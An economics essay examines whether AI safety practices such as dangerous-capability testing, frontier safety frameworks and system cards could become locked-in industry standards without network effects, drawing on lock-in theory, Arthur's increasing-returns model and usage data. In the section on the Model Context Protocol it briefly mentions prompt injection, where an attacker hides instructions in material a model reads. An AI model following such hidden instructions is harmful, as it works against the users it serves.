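# Can AI safety practices become locked-in industry standards without network effects?

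## Standards, network effects and lock-in explained

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before releasing a model, these labs usually check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The checks take expert time and can delay a launch. If every frontier lab ran the same check in the same way before every release, what would stop one of them from dropping it?

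Economists explain the persistence of many industrial standards by the need for compatibility. A manufacturer that gave up the usual plug shape would be selling appliances that fit no socket, so it keeps the plug whatever it thinks of the design. A lab that skipped a safety test would not have this problem. Its model would write code and connect to other software as before, and customers who use several labs' models at once, which economists call multi-homing, might never notice. So if a safety practice (a repeated way of aligning, testing, documenting or restricting an AI model) is to last across rival companies, something other than compatibility will have to sustain it. Whether such a thing exists is largely an empirical question, but much of the confusion about it arises because "standard" and "lock-in" each have several meanings.

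### Kinds of standard

Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, sorts standards by their economic function. A compatibility standard, such as a plug shape or a file format, lets products or users work together. A minimum quality or safety standard sets the lowest acceptable level. In Tassey's motor oil example, a carmaker specifies the least lubrication that a new engine needs, and oil companies then compete on price at that level or offer something better. Measurement standards, which Tassey classifies under "information", specify how to test and describe a product, so that buyers and sellers do not dispute whether it performs as claimed. Variety-reduction standards limit the number of versions of a product, for instance by restricting screws to a few thread widths, so that factories can produce each version in bulk.

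Most standards are not about compatibility, although economists have studied compatibility standards more than other kinds. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, put compatibility standards at roughly 43 percent of the American National Standards catalogue, and much of the remainder concerns safety and the measurement of performance. That percentage is a share of documents, so it doesn't show how many firms follow each standard or why. The bodies that write standards typically have no power to enforce them.

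### Four safety practices

Four practices will serve as the main examples. The first is training on human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers, the lab trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the lab then adjusts the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the main model better at following instructions and less likely to produce harmful answers, so a lab has commercial reasons to do it. It is a production technique and fits none of Tassey's categories neatly. The closest is variety reduction, in the loose sense that the industry settled on a family of similar methods out of many conceivable ways to shape a model's behaviour.

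A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified harmful thing or help a person do it. One design, the uplift trial, compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. Another compares the model's answers to long biology questions with those of experts. A shared version of these measurement practices would be a measurement standard.

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and the company must apply stronger safeguards to it. The framework is a minimum safety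 standard, but oddly, it is written by the supplier rather than set by the customer, who sets the minimum in the motor-oil case.

Finally, a system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model, reporting the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* committed the company to keep publishing its test findings with each frontier release. Readers can compare two labs' cards only where the labs measured the same things. This is still a problem, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents.

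None of the four is a compatibility standard, although people sometimes describe them in the language of compatibility. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia, a standards effort, aims to make safety practices "interoperable" across organisations and jurisdictions. Presumably this means that one organisation could rely on another's test results. That would be useful, but it is what a measurement standard provides, and a lab that did not take part would still have a working product.

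### Products, processes and who decides

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes product standards from process standards. Product standards specify things like the dimensions of a shipping container, while process standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, cover how an organisation works, whatever it makes. The four safety practices are mostly processes, since they fix what a lab does before and around a release. Anyone can measure a container, but a customer cannot tell from using a model whether its maker ran a particular test, which is one reason Cihon expected weak market pressure for such standards. Tassey adds that standards for measurement and the like tend to be competitively neutral, so firms have less reason to fight over them than over, say, the design of an operating system. But these standards also resemble public infrastructure, in which firms tend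 to invest too little.

Standards also differ in how they come to apply. A de facto standard is a practice that most of an industry follows although no law or formal body requires it. Firms can also negotiate a standard in a committee or consortium, or a government can make one compulsory. Farrell and Simcoe point out that people commonly use "de jure", the usual opposite of "de facto", for standards that firms have negotiated in a standard-setting organisation, which nobody has to follow. Because "de jure" sounds like "required by law", the terms "negotiated" and "legally required" are less likely to mislead.

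Frontier safety frameworks have gone through all of these stages in about three years. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) recounts that the company hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. California then passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, developers must describe how they define and assess their capability thresholds. They still largely decide for themselves where to set those thresholds.

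Negotiation continues alongside the law, and OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

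### Network effects and switching costs

A network effect is the gain one adopter gets because others have adopted the same thing. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish direct and indirect network effects. In a direct network effect, users benefit one another. For example, the more people speak Spanish, the more conversations a new learner can have. An indirect network effect works through another side of the market. A games console with many owners attracts developers, and the extra games benefit every owner, even if the owners never play together.

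A switching cost is what an adopter loses or pays by changing to an alternative. In Farrell and Klemperer's account, it arises when someone has made an investment specific to one supplier and would have to repeat it for another. Someone who moves a bank account, for example, needs new cards and has to set up payment instructions again. One estimate they cite for Finnish bank accounts ranges from zero to 11 percent of the average balance. Switching costs can also be partly psychological. Another study in their survey found that households changing breakfast cereals behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands.

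A network effect ties an adopter to what others do now, while a switching cost ties it to its own past choices. Both ideas come from markets in which the adopter keeps needing the product. Someone who leaves a bank needs another bank, and a railway that gives up one track gauge has to lay another. But a lab can drop a safety test without replacing it, and save the money. An ordinary switching cost therefore discourages a lab from changing to a competing test much more than it discourages the lab from giving up testing.

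Cihon distinguishes "network" standards from "enforced" ones. Wi-Fi needed an institution to write the protocol but needs hardly any policing, because a device that departs from it fails to connect. Someone has to check compliance with a pollution standard, because each factory would do better by ignoring it while its neighbours complied. Safety testing looks more like the pollution case to the extent that a dangerous model would mainly harm people other than its maker and its customers.

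### Path dependence and lock-in

In a survey of the subject, Puffert defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not simply on current conditions. The standard example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Engineers since have usually preferred a broader gauge.

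Sunk investment is only part of the explanation, since no gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use. Track and wheels have to match, however, and a railway hardly ever replaces both at once, so each replacement copies the old gauge. Connecting lines also gain from sharing a gauge, which is a network effect. These are the three conditions that the economist Paul David listed in the 1980s: parts that depend on one another, returns that rise with common use, and investments that are hard to reverse. (W. Brian Arthur's model, from the same decade, showed how chance events among early adopters can settle the result when payoffs rise with adoption.)

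Lock-in is a narrower idea. A practice is locked in when it persists because past adoption has made leaving difficult or expensive, even if adopters starting afresh would choose another. Path dependence, by contrast, describes how an outcome arose. A lab might use a certain biology test only because a contractor happened to offer it at the right moment, but be able to replace it next month without difficulty or expense. That would be path dependence without lock-in. Farrell and Klemperer also warn that lock-in is seldom absolute, so it is usually better to ask how large a gain would induce an adopter to leave.

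Economists mostly treat lock-in as a problem because it can preserve inferior technology. For safety practices, though, it could be useful. If a test benefits the public but burdens the lab, lock-in might keep the test in use even when the lab is tempted to drop it. It would also make a bad test just as hard to drop.

### Spread, uniform, lasting, locked in

Evidence that a practice is common does not show that it is secure, though people often use it that way. Four claims about a practice are distinct: that most firms follow it, that they follow it in the same form, that it has existed for some time, and that it is locked in. Frontier safety frameworks show that some of these claims can be true when others are not.

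The frameworks have spread, but their contents vary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Labs also measure the same danger differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns the help a model gives novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold refers to significant help for people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. A model could in principle cross one of these thresholds and not another, so the opening question simplifies when it refers to the "same test".

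Whether a safety policy has lasted depends on whether one counts the document or its contents. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, in force since July 2026, and the contents have changed a great deal over that time.

A practice can be widespread and long-established without being locked in. The test for lock-in is whether adopters would keep the practice if past investment and other firms' choices no longer mattered. If they would, they keep it for its merits or because something outside compels them, and lock-in does not explain its persistence. If they would drop it, or would have no reason to prefer it to the alternative, then past investment and other firms' choices keep it in place.

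Driving on one side of the road is one of the purest cases of lock-in. A driver alone in a country with no other cars, and no roads or vehicles built for either side, would have no reason to prefer the right to the left. Where people drive on the right, they do so because everyone else does, and because the junctions and steering wheels suit it. A government can still undo this lock-in, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from left to right on a single morning in September 1967.

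Hand-washing before surgery comes out the other way. It is nearly universal and very old, so it might look just as locked in. But a surgeon who washes protects the patient on the table whatever happens in other hospitals, and a hospital with no history of the practice would have every reason to start. It needs no lock-in to survive. (Individual staff in a hurry may still skip it, which is a reminder to be clear about who the adopter is.)

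The test depends on knowing how good the alternative is, which can be contentious, as it is for the QWERTY keyboard. David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because typing schools had taught it first. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious and, as Puffert reports, cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at no more than two to six percent. If that estimate is right, a typist choosing afresh would have only a slight reason to prefer Dvorak, and the most famous example of lock-in is a mild one.

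The answer for a published safety framework differs between the act of publishing it and the promises it contains. Anthropic credits its framework with pushing its own staff to develop stronger safeguards. A lab would get that benefit even if no rival had a framework, so to that extent publishing resembles hand-washing. California's law now gives labs a second reason to publish, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The law may keep labs publishing for a long time, but this is not lock-in in the sense of the test, and a repeal would remove the legal requirement.

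Promises that demand more of a company have fared worse. In December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting the development of a model. Two months later Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The frameworks vary a good deal, so the eight companies had not all made the same pledge. Still, seven other companies had a halting condition on paper, and this was not enough to keep Anthropic from leaving. Its rivals' choices pushed it away from the practice, whereas a plug maker's rivals would have given it a reason to keep to the standard.

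## How much pressure AI companies face to be compatible

The idea that AI companies have little need to be compatible with one another rests on two separate claims, that customers gain little from using the same model as other customers and that labs gain little from using the same safety practices as other labs. Evidence for the claim about customers does not establish the claim about labs, because network effects can exist among users without existing among labs, and vice versa. Most people don't care which bank their neighbours use, yet banks gain a great deal from sharing a format for payment messages. Conversely, if every office in a city used ChatGPT so that colleagues could exchange saved prompts, OpenAI's business there would be very secure, but Google would have no more reason than before to copy OpenAI's biology tests.

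### Network effects among users

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, asked whether the market for AI models might tip, leaving one or a few firms with nearly all of it, as happened with many digital platforms. They attribute the tipping of those earlier markets to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. They consider network effects much weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gets no significant direct benefit when someone else joins. The data feedback loop comes closest to a network effect, because more users generate more training data, which can improve the model for everyone. But they note that such data is not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by Joshua Gans showing that the loop can even favour a lagging firm if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

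They worry more about cost. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer labs. This could concentrate the industry without any network effects. If only one lab survived, its safety practices would become the industry's by default, though they wouldn't be a standard shared among competitors.

So far the market has become less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The fall is equivalent to going from slightly more than two equal-sized firms to almost five. Strong network effects would be hard to reconcile with this fall, though weak ones are not the only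 possible explanation for it.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives more detailed evidence from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can access hundreds of models. It tracks the daily usage of 249 models from January to April 2025 and examines the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. In a market with strong network effects, a new product usually struggles until enough people have switched to it, but these three models did not struggle.

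However, fast adoption did not always draw customers from rivals. Claude 3.7 took usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5, with no obvious fall in the use of DeepSeek or OpenAI models. The two Gemini releases seemed mostly to add new usage. Fradkin acknowledges that other events in the same weeks could have affected the numbers. OpenRouter's data also exclude direct use of ChatGPT, and its traffic comes disproportionately from coding and role-playing apps.

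Fradkin also found multi-homing in all four of the popular apps he examined, two for coding and two for chatting with invented characters. Each sent its traffic to a mix of models. But an app with thousands of users could show a mix even if every user stuck to one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which supersedes Fradkin's paper, partly resolves this by using records of individual firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. More than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several still put over 90 percent of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this to mean that firms were mainly experimenting.

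This weakens the case for widespread multi-homing, but perhaps not by much, because the Azure figures don't measure how many firms used more than one lab. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in that period, so a firm with two models in the data would usually have had two from OpenAI. A firm that used one model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would have counted as a single-model customer. On OpenRouter, where customers could choose freely, Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed in February.

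Surveys find more multi-homing, though they tend to reach enthusiasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 388 responses from users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4 percent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 52.9 percent at least three. The survey recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. About four-fifths of respondents used AI chat daily, and software developers were the largest occupational group. A sample of the general public would probably show less multi-homing. The figures also include people who switched assistants once during the six months and never went back.

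Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives in which 81 percent of large companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68 percent in mid-2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the survey and invests in OpenAI. Costa also mentions a panel of roughly 1,000 companies, which he describes as independent, in which about 85 percent used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic. If both percentages refer to the whole panel, at least 40 percent of the companies must have used both. That is well below 81 percent, but it is a minimum and doesn't depend on an investor's survey.

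OpenRouter data for 2026 show how far usage can shift between AI models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models (those whose makers keep the parameters private) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received 64 percent of traffic in January 2025, 62 percent a year later and 23 percent in July 2026. But the weekly volume of these models grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text in which sellers measure usage. The labs lost share mainly because new usage went elsewhere, so the fall does not show that existing customers left. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, so its customers probably switch more readily than most.

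### Customers who stay

Companies can use several suppliers and still rarely drop any of them. Costa cites a survey in which only 11 percent of enterprise teams had switched model providers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. These figures come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic and so has an interest in enterprise customers appearing loyal.

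Costa argues that companies keep buying from more labs because the models are good at different things. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. In 2025 it found that seven models, three of them from other labs, beat its original system on its own legal test, and it added Anthropic and Google as suppliers. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report on OpenRouter's traffic, shows a similar split. Closed models' share of role-playing traffic fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent late that year, while Anthropic kept more than 60 percent of spending on programming in most weeks over much the same period. Customers who stay with a model because it does the job better would stay without a network effect.

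Some of the loyalty may instead reflect switching costs. Taboga's examples include chat history, the set-up of coding agents, and prompts and internal tests that a company has tuned to one model's behaviour. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter tokens despite costing several times as much as open ones, which Taboga takes as evidence that customers pay partly to avoid migration. Even so, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

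Habit may matter too. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while people who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. However, people who began elsewhere may have had different tastes.

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect switching costs to rise. They think customers can change the model itself at minimal cost, because routing software can redirect requests from one lab to another. But labs increasingly sell products with memory and agents that take part in a company's daily work. An agent that has worked with every team accumulates knowledge that nobody has written down, and replacing it could be harder than replacing ordinary business software. Narayanan and Kapur are unsure how long this advantage will last, since large customers can insist on being able to take their data elsewhere and open standards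 might keep agents interchangeable. They also find that labs' attempts to build marketplaces around their models, such as OpenAI's GPT store, have so far failed or stayed too small to retain customers.

Those marketplaces would have created a network effect among users. Memory and workflow tools do not, because an agent's knowledge of a company is useful to that company whether or not anyone else uses the same lab's products. If these tools make it hard for customers to switch labs, they could help or harm safety practices. A lab would face less pressure to cut testing in order to launch first, but it would also lose fewer customers if they learned it had cut testing.

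### Where compatibility does pay

Labs have much stronger reasons to be compatible when their models have to work with other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which might give access to a company's sales database, and any application that supports the protocol can then use it. Without a shared protocol, every pairing of an application with a tool might need its own connector, so ten applications and a thousand tools could require 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

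This produces an indirect network effect like that of a games console, with MCP servers in the place of games.

The labs adopted MCP quickly. Anthropic made it public in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April, according to a newsletter from TinyFish. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) took over MCP from Anthropic, it announced that by December 2025 there were more than 10,000 published servers and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects. The Stack reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies each paid $350,000 for influence over its direction. OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents instructions about a project, also spread quickly. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and by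 December more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it and Google's coding tool supported it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also followed Anthropic's safety framework within months, so speed alone does not demonstrate pressure to be compatible. Each lab set its own thresholds in its framework, and the frameworks still worked as company policies, whereas an MCP connection works only if both ends follow the same specification. A lab that abandoned MCP would cut its products off from thousands of servers, and its customers would notice the same day.

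Labs do not always have to agree for this kind of compatibility to exist. OpenRouter offers developers a single programming interface for models from many labs and handles the differences between them. Korinek and Vipra expected common interfaces to make it easier for business customers to change models, so compatibility can reduce customer lock-in, though it doesn't remove it. Taboga counts setting up MCP as a switching cost, because a company that changes supplier may have to redo its credentials and access rules even though the servers still work.

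MCP also shows that pressure to be compatible does not favor safety. In April 2025, the same month Google DeepMind adopted it, security researchers reported several vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Adoption still continued, which isn't surprising given what a lab would have lost by staying out.

### Network effects among labs

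Shared safety practices also bring some compatibility gains. There seem to be no good measurements of these gains, but we can roughly estimate their size by asking who receives them and what a lab would lose by dropping the practices.

Comparable test results are probably the kind of compatibility most valuable to outsiders. Costa observes that labs' system cards differ in content, detail and how often they are updated, so a company that licenses models from three labs has to reconcile three formats and do three security reviews. Comparability is therefore more useful when customers multi-home, because a customer with only one supplier has less to compare. The labs themselves gain less. A common format might spare them some questionnaires and speed up sales, but only a lab with good results would welcome the comparison. A bank choosing a model is also likely to care more about where its data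 goes than about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, so customers' demand for comparability may not extend to the tests that matter most for public safety.

A common format for reporting incidents would let labs learn from attacks on each other's models. If reports could be processed automatically, a lab could check its own models for a weakness within hours of another lab reporting it. Each additional lab that reported would make the system more useful to all of them, which is a network effect. The effect would be large if serious attacks tended to work on several labs' models. But a lab could benefit from the others' reports without filing any of its own, unless the others shared reports only with labs that contributed. MCP doesn't have this problem, because a lab can't use MCP servers without supporting the protocol.

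Reusable evaluation software is closer to the MCP case. Running a test involves giving the model its tasks, connecting it to any tools it needs and scoring the results. Labs that use the same software for this can run one another's tests with little extra work, and a correction by one lab helps the rest. The gain is real but limited to engineering time. Experts still have to interpret the results, and a bad result can still delay a launch. A lab can also translate a test into its own software if it has to, which is tedious but nothing like losing access to 10,000 servers. (The tools and experience that a lab builds up over time may give it a separate reason to continue, whatever other labs use.)

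Outside evaluators who serve several labs can spread the cost of designing a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $1 million to design and $100,000 to run on one lab's model. A lab that designs and runs the test alone pays $1.1 million. Four labs that hire the same evaluator and split the design cost pay $350,000 each. If one lab leaves to design an equally expensive test of its own, it pays $750,000 more. If it leaves and stops testing, it saves $350,000, and the other three pay about $433,000 each.

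On these numbers, the labs have a strong reason to use the same test, but sharing the cost gives them no reason to test in the first place. The same is largely true of common software and comparable results. I therefore expect compatibility gains to have a moderate effect on which tests labs use and a small effect on whether they continue testing. The gains could still help indirectly, since a cheaper test is easier to keep.

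Labs would face stronger pressure to keep a safety practice if it were part of something that has to be compatible. For instance, MCP servers could be built to reject any application that did not ask the user's permission before deleting files. A lab that dropped the permission step could then no longer use those servers. This might work for controls on what agents do, but dangerous-capability evaluations take place before release and don't affect whether a model works with, say, a sales database. The database's owner could require proof of testing before allowing a connection, but the lab would then be testing to satisfy a customer's rule, not to meet a technical requirement.

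## What economic models say about lock-in without network effects

Compatibility seems to give labs only weak reasons to keep testing. But a practice can become more rewarding as people use it, for example when early users find faults that later users can avoid. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a model in which this effect alone can lock a market into one of two technologies. The model's basic version describes learning better than it describes network effects, though economists often cite it when they discuss the latter.

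### How past use can lock in a practice

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Arthur counts any method of achieving an economic purpose as a technology, so a way of testing AI models qualifies. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each picks the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Type R adopters naturally prefer A, and type S adopters naturally prefer B. Each new adopter is equally likely to be either type.

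The payoff from a technology is a base value plus *r* times the number of earlier adoptions. Write *H* for the base value of the technology an adopter prefers, *L* for the base value of the other one, and *a* and *b* for the numbers of earlier adoptions of A and B. (Arthur lets these values differ between the types, which changes little.)

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *H* + *ra* | *L* + *rb* |
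| Type S | *L* + *ra* | *H* + *rb* |

A type S adopter abandons its own preference when A pays more despite the lower base value, that is, when *L* + *ra* > *H* + *rb*. Rearranging gives

*a* − *b* > (*H* − *L*) / *r*.

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the strength of the adopter's preference, measured in adoptions. Once the lead passes this threshold, type S adopters choose A, as type R adopters already do. Every new adoption then adds to the lead, so it can never shrink. The same happens with B if it gets far enough ahead.

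Between the two thresholds, each adopter follows its own preference. The lead rises by one when a type R adopter arrives and falls by one when a type S adopter arrives, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. With an unlimited supply of adopters, this random walk is certain to reach one of the thresholds eventually. Which one it reaches depends on the order of arrival, so knowing all the payoffs is not enough to predict it.

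The model works for any source of a positive *r*, and Arthur's main example is "learning by using". Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once they were flying, and later buyers got the improved designs. In the basic model, each adopter's version stays fixed after adoption, so later adoptions don't benefit that adopter. A network effect is different because someone who owns a telephone gains when a friend buys one next year. Arthur notes that where conventions or standards compete, payoffs usually depend on future adoptions as well as past ones, so adopters have to guess what others will do.

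A lab also keeps what it learned from its rivals' mistakes. If it learned how to run a biology test this way, it will still know how after every rival has stopped testing. A telephone, however, is useless to the last subscriber because there is nobody left to call. So *r* can be positive even if no lab gains anything from what the others are doing now.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two ways to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Method A is an uplift trial, and method B compares the model's answers with those of experts. A lab gets a base payoff of 10, in arbitrary units, from the method it prefers and 8 from the other, and each earlier use of a method adds 0.5 to that method's payoff.

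The threshold is (10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4. At a lead of exactly four, a lab that prefers the trailing method is indifferent. If indifferent labs stick with their own preference, the market locks in at a lead of five. For example, if labs have used A 15 times and B 10 times, a type S lab gets 8 + 7.5 = 15.5 from A and 10 + 5 = 15 from B. A type R lab gets 17.5 from A and 13 from B, so both types choose A.

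A random walk that starts midway between two barriers, each *k* steps away, takes *k*² steps on average to reach one. Here *k* is 5, so lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average, though one time in sixteen the first five labs all have the same preference and it takes only five. The first few labs' preferences strongly affect the outcome. If the first three happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent.

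The average number of adoptions before lock-in is the square of the required lead, so it is very sensitive to *r*, the amount each adoption adds to the payoff. If *r* were 1 instead of 0.5, lock-in would require a lead of three and take nine adoptions on average. Puffert's version of the model has the same base payoffs but an *r* of only 0.1, so it requires a lead of 21, which takes 441 adoptions on average.

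If *r* is zero, a type R lab always gets 10 from A and 8 from B, whatever other labs have done. One method may still get ahead by chance, and a lead of about ten after 100 adoptions would not be unusual. But that lead gives the next lab no reason to choose the leading method. Each method's market share tends towards one half, and no lock-in occurs.

Lock-in also becomes more expensive to undo over time. When A leads B by 15 to 10, a regulator could bring type S labs back to B by paying them slightly more than 0.5 per use. After another 20 uses of A, the payment would have to exceed 10.5. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should "tilt" the process at the outset. The same advice applies to anyone who wants labs to settle on a good test.

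The winner in the model isn't necessarily the better technology. In a variant that Puffert describes, one technology starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 0.1 per adoption, while a second starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The second would be the better choice after 30 adoptions, but nobody adopts it because each adopter in turn does better with the first. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who can foresee this and coordinate will avoid it. Their reply seems stronger for labs than for typists because ten labs can talk to each other, though they would still have to recognise early which test would improve faster.

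### What changes with about ten labs

Arthur assumes an infinite pool of adopters and acknowledges that lock-in is no longer certain with a finite pool. If each of ten labs chooses a method once, one method gets five labs ahead only about 22 percent of the time. Even then, few labs may be left to lock in. If method A leads seven to two after nine labs have chosen, only the tenth lab's choice is affected, and the two labs that chose B keep using it.

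Arthur's model is more relevant if each AI model release counts as an adoption. Ten labs that each released four models a year would produce 25 adoptions in under eight months. Labs could also reconsider with each release, which Arthur's adopters cannot do. Once A led by five, labs using B would switch at their next release, and the whole industry would end up with A.

Counting releases, however, makes the outcome depend less on chance and mostly on the labs' initial preferences, because the same labs release repeatedly and their preferences stay the same. Suppose six of the ten labs prefer A, so that each release has a 60 percent chance of coming from a type R lab. A wins 88 percent of the time by the standard formula for a gambler's chance of ruin, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this case.

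A release should count only if other labs learn something from it that stays useful. Suppose models change so fast that labs can learn only from the four most recent tests. The lead in useful experience could then never exceed four, so lock-in would never happen in the example. Lock-in would also never happen if there were little to learn. If each method stops improving after four uses, a type S lab can get at most 10 from A, which it can get from B with no experience. Arthur makes the general point that two technologies can share a market once the gains from learning run out.

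Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with 10,000 adopters and found other ways to prevent lock-in. Halving *r* was often enough. Under the square rule, and with their numbers, this raises the average wait for lock-in from about 3,700 adoptions to about 14,600, which is more than the simulation included. Lock-in also mostly disappeared when adopters ignored any lead smaller than 5 percent of the market, or when they kept their preference unless giving it up gained them at least 5 percent.

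The last two results depend on large numbers of adopters, so they would matter less for labs. In a market of 10,000, people could easily overlook a lead of 61, which is under 1 percent, but a lead of five after 25 adoptions is 20 percent. In the worked example, a type S lab that insisted on a 5 percent gain would hold out at 15 to 10 but give in at 16 to 10.

A more serious difficulty is that a lab can choose not to test, whereas Arthur's adopters have to choose something because each is replacing a worn-out machine. Suppose that skipping the test has a payoff of 12, because the model reaches customers sooner. No lab would then run either test, so nobody would learn anything. But if a law or a scare led labs to use method A five times, its payoff to a type R lab would be 12.5, and the lab would keep testing by choice. Shared learning would then lock in testing itself, not just the choice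 of test.

Whether this could happen depends on what labs learn. If experience only makes a test cheaper, a lab that gains nothing from the results will still prefer to skip it, because even a cheap test costs something. Learning alone could sustain testing only if it made the results more useful to the lab, for instance by helping it fix faults that customers care about. So learning, like compatibility, explains much better why labs might use the same test than why they would test at all.

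### Learning that stays inside a lab

Arthur assumes that everyone has access to every technology, and he excludes trade secrets and proprietary methods in a footnote. This is a strong assumption for dangerous-capability evaluations. A lab may keep the details of a biology test private to protect its commercial position or to avoid helping someone make a weapon.

Suppose a lab learns only from its own tests, so *r* multiplies only its own past uses of a method. A type R lab starts with A, which pays 10, while B pays 8. A pays 10.5 at the second release and 15 after ten uses, while B still pays 8, so the lab would then lose 7 by switching for its next release. A type S lab builds up the same advantage for B. Each lab is locked into its own practice, more firmly each year, but no industry standard emerges.

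Firms usually learn from both their own production and that of other firms. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. Firms learned three times as much from an additional unit of their own output as from an additional unit of another firm's. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found significant spillovers between firms making another type of memory chip, but most of the learning was internal.

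There is no particular reason for the same ratio to hold for AI evaluations, but it makes a useful illustration. Suppose ten labs release models at the same rate, and each lab gains 0.5 from each of its own past uses of a method and a third of that from each use by another lab. A lab learns less from each outside use, but there are nine times as many of them. If the other nine labs all use A, a lab that prefers B will give it up after three rounds of releases. If seven of the nine use A, it will take seven rounds. If only six use A, the lab will stay with B for good.

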